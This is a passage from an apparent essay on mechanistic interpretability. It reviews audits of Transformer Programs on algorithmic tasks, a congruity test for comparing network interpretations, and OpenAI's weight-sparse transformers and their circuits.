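| Those, plus the slots that the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

In the last five rows, "those" means the lookup table's contents and the final scores. The design can express a solution, but training usually failed to find that solution when it also had to find one of the attention choices. The first head's rule was a partial exception, since one of its three runs reached 99.1%.

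### Failures that test scores miss

Lee and colleagues audited Transformer Programs on nine algorithmic tasks. They separated three requirements: the design must be able to express a correct program, training must find it, and someone must be able to verify that it is correct. For the baseline, they trained 2,160 networks, using five seeds for each of 48 size combinations on each task.

An answer also counted as right only if every part of it was right. The best baseline for addition got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. In frequency ranking, where a program has to list the values in its input from most to least common, the figures were 83% and 16%.

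A program can score perfectly on complete answers and still contain errors. In the histogram task, a program has to replace each value in the input with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program got every sampled test input right, but a solver that searches for violations of the task's rules found that, given seven copies of the number 4, the program answered 6 at every position instead of 7.

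The Python code shows part of the cause. The program counts seven copies correctly, but its last step can output only the labels 1 to 6 because no training example had the label 7. An ordinary network could make the same mistake, but the cause would be harder to find.

Lee and colleagues then checked another network of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. It failed on 42. The right count was 6 in 36 of those cases, and the network did have a label for 6, so the missing label was not the whole explanation. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

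After the researchers added training examples with large counts, five networks with different seeds got all 335,922 inputs right. The same approach worked much less well for sorting. The five ordinary training runs had failed on 4, 9, 9, 13 and 20 of the 19,530 possible lists. Adding lists with many repeated digits raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48, and changing the share of such lists raised it further. Only one of about 30 exploratory retraining runs sorted every list correctly.

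Some networks lost a good solution when training forced them to make definite choices. An addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the Python program extracted at that point got only 14.2% right. In another task, counting how many values share the same frequency, all five seeds scored above 99.89% with mixed choices. By the end of training, their scores ranged from 32% to 100%.

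Verification also becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For one program, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs with seven tokens and had not finished those with eight tokens after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length. With the same six possible values at each of 20 positions, there would be about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ inputs, too many to run.

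A program can be hard to understand as a whole even when each of its parts is readable. The baseline program for frequency ranking has 2,145 lines of code and 96 learned parts. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1 but answers 4, 4, 1. In the scores for second place, 3 narrowly leads 4, by 15.89 to 15.80, until one part adds its scores. That part correctly counts four copies of 4, but it then subtracts 8.58 from the score for 3 and only 1.45 from the score for 4, which puts 4 ahead. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but could not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

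### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

If two networks learn different-looking programs, researchers need to know whether the difference matters. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their definition doesn't require writing down what either network does. Under it, swapping two unused entries in a rule produces an equivalent interpretation, but replacing a sorting method with a counting method usually doesn't.

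Their test first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. It then asks whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time. The test repeats this in both directions for many variants and calculates

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

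where s adds the two shares of cases in which the network's own variant was closer. If both shares are 50%, s is 1 and the congruity is 1. If both are 90%, s is 1.8 and the congruity is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva had calibrated this score on handwritten programs for checking a list of numbers. They also tried it on language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Other researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models. The congruity scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them.

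Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. GPT-2's next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its own naming of parts of speech, slightly higher than the handwritten sorting programs scored against one another. The result also depends on which parts the researchers vary, because this determines how small a difference between interpretations the test can detect.

Sun and Toneva prove limits on what similar representations can establish. Leaving out terms for approximation error, the distance d between two interpretations satisfies

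D/(1 + λ) ≤ d ≤ D + κ₁ + κ₂

where D is the distance between the representations, and λ measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect them. Each κ is the largest distance between two networks that fit the same interpretation, so it is large for vague interpretations. If D is 0.1 but both κ values are 3, the interpretations could be up to 6.1 apart. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a shared algorithm only if the interpretations are specific enough.

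This test could show how much readable networks differ between training runs, but Sun and Toneva don't report such a comparison. An appendix to their paper describes how to obtain different programs for one task by training Transformer Programs with different random choices.

### Transformers with few connections

A less severe restriction keeps ordinary attention but removes most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so the researchers expected each unit to have a clearer meaning.

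Training starts with all the weights in use. After every step of AdamW, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The networks also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of units that can still do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activation on ordinary training text. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

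Averaged over 20 tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense network with a similar loss on its training text. Part of this difference may come from counting every nonzero weight as a connection. Two groups of 12 units have about 144 connections between them in a dense network, where almost every weight is nonzero, but might have only a dozen in a sparse one. The count alone can't show whether the sparse network uses a simpler algorithm or carries out the same one with fewer connections.

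The circuits are better evidence that the networks are readable. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the network uses to close the string.

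Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but text prediction worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

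### Whether a small circuit describes the full network

A circuit is faithful if it works the way the full network does. To check this, Gao and colleagues show that the circuit alone can do the task and that the full network does it badly once they remove the circuit. They remove units by freezing them at their average activation, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent.

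A circuit can pass the checks for both sufficiency and necessity and still leave out something important. Suppose one part of a network adds 4 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and another subtracts 3. The full network gives the right answer a probability of 73%. If the part that subtracts 3 is near zero on ordinary text, freezing it at its average removes its effect, and the probability rises to 98%. The search selects for small circuits with a low loss on the task, not for circuits that match the full network's outputs, so it would drop that part. Removing the part that adds 4 would still ruin the full network's performance, so the circuit would pass both checks.

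The best reply is to use a circuit to predict errors the full network has not yet made. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One unit in the circuit detects opening brackets. The circuit averages this unit's signal over all the preceding tokens and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among ten. When the researchers made nested lists longer, the full network started closing them with one bracket instead of two. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are good evidence that the circuit describes an important part of the full network's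 method, though they don't test every connection in the circuit.

Dense networks of similar ability also made mistakes on the longer lists. This suggests that they also average over the text but doesn't prove it, since other methods of counting brackets might also become less accurate with length. A stricter test would check whether the dense networks' errors increase at the rate expected from averaging.

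### Bridges to an existing network

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse network directly to an ordinary, dense one. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges", which translate the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back before each attention or fully connected layer. One part of the loss measures translation errors. Another part uses hybrid runs, which start in one network and finish in the other, and penalizes outputs that differ from the original dense network's.

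In one experiment, the researchers found a unit in the sparse network that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense network a string that began with a double mark, then changed its activations in the way that corresponded to switching this unit to "single". This made the dense network much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a unit that detects lines of code ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

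Bridges can help researchers find useful features in a dense network, but they can't show that sparse and dense networks naturally learn the same computation. The training penalizes differences between the two, so some agreement is expected. Isolating the effect of the restriction requires sparse networks trained separately. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the dense network normally uses the sparse network's circuit, because steering can change the output through a different route.

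### What differences between readable networks imply

The Transformer Programs show that even a highly restrictive design can allow several solutions to the same task. The five sorting networks had 4, 9, 9, 13 and 20 failures, so they must compute at least four different functions, although each one sorts more than 99.8% of all lists correctly. Programs can also sort by different methods. When Friedman and colleagues removed all the parts that do counting, the best program still got 99.99% of tokens right in sorting, whereas the program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand relies on counting.

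Variation among readable networks shows that restriction doesn't guarantee a single solution, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary networks vary. The restriction may cause some of the variation itself. The five networks that ended between 32% and 100% had all been nearly perfect before training forced them to make definite choices, a stage ordinary networks never go through. Ordinary networks also have more freedom, but extra freedom can make networks more alike, as when wider image classifiers learned more similar representations.

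Fitting the data also doesn't guarantee that training finds the program the designer had in mind. The histogram program fitted all its test data even though it could not answer 7, and the sorting program relied on rules of thumb. A defender of readable designs can reply that readability helps here, because Lee and colleagues found the faults, changed the training data and then checked every possible input. This worked for the histogram networks, but only because there were few possible inputs and the data happened to help. The check established that the five networks give the same answers, but they could still compute them in different ways.

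A single readable network is weak evidence about how an ordinary one works. The two may differ because of the restriction, as with the missing "less than" rule, or simply because of their seeds. Unrestricted networks also vary between seeds, so there may be no single ordinary computation to match. Even when researchers compare two networks closely, they may disagree about whether the algorithms are the same, as they did over the Clock and the Pizza.

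The most convincing reply is that a readable network can provide a hypothesis to test on ordinary ones, as the bracket circuit did. The readable network doesn't need to be typical for this, because the evidence comes from the ordinary network's behaviour. Gao and colleagues hope to find circuit patterns that recur in sparse and dense networks of many sizes. As preliminary support, they report that largely the same tokens are easy or hard for both kinds of network to predict. However, networks with different algorithms could also share that pattern, since some tokens are harder to predict by any method.

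A direct test would train several readable and several ordinary networks on the same task, with different seeds, and compare their computations. If readable networks differed from ordinary ones no more than ordinary networks differed from each other, the restriction probably would not have changed the kind of solution. If the two groups clearly differed, researchers could still learn from the readable networks which solutions are possible, but not which one an ordinary network has found.
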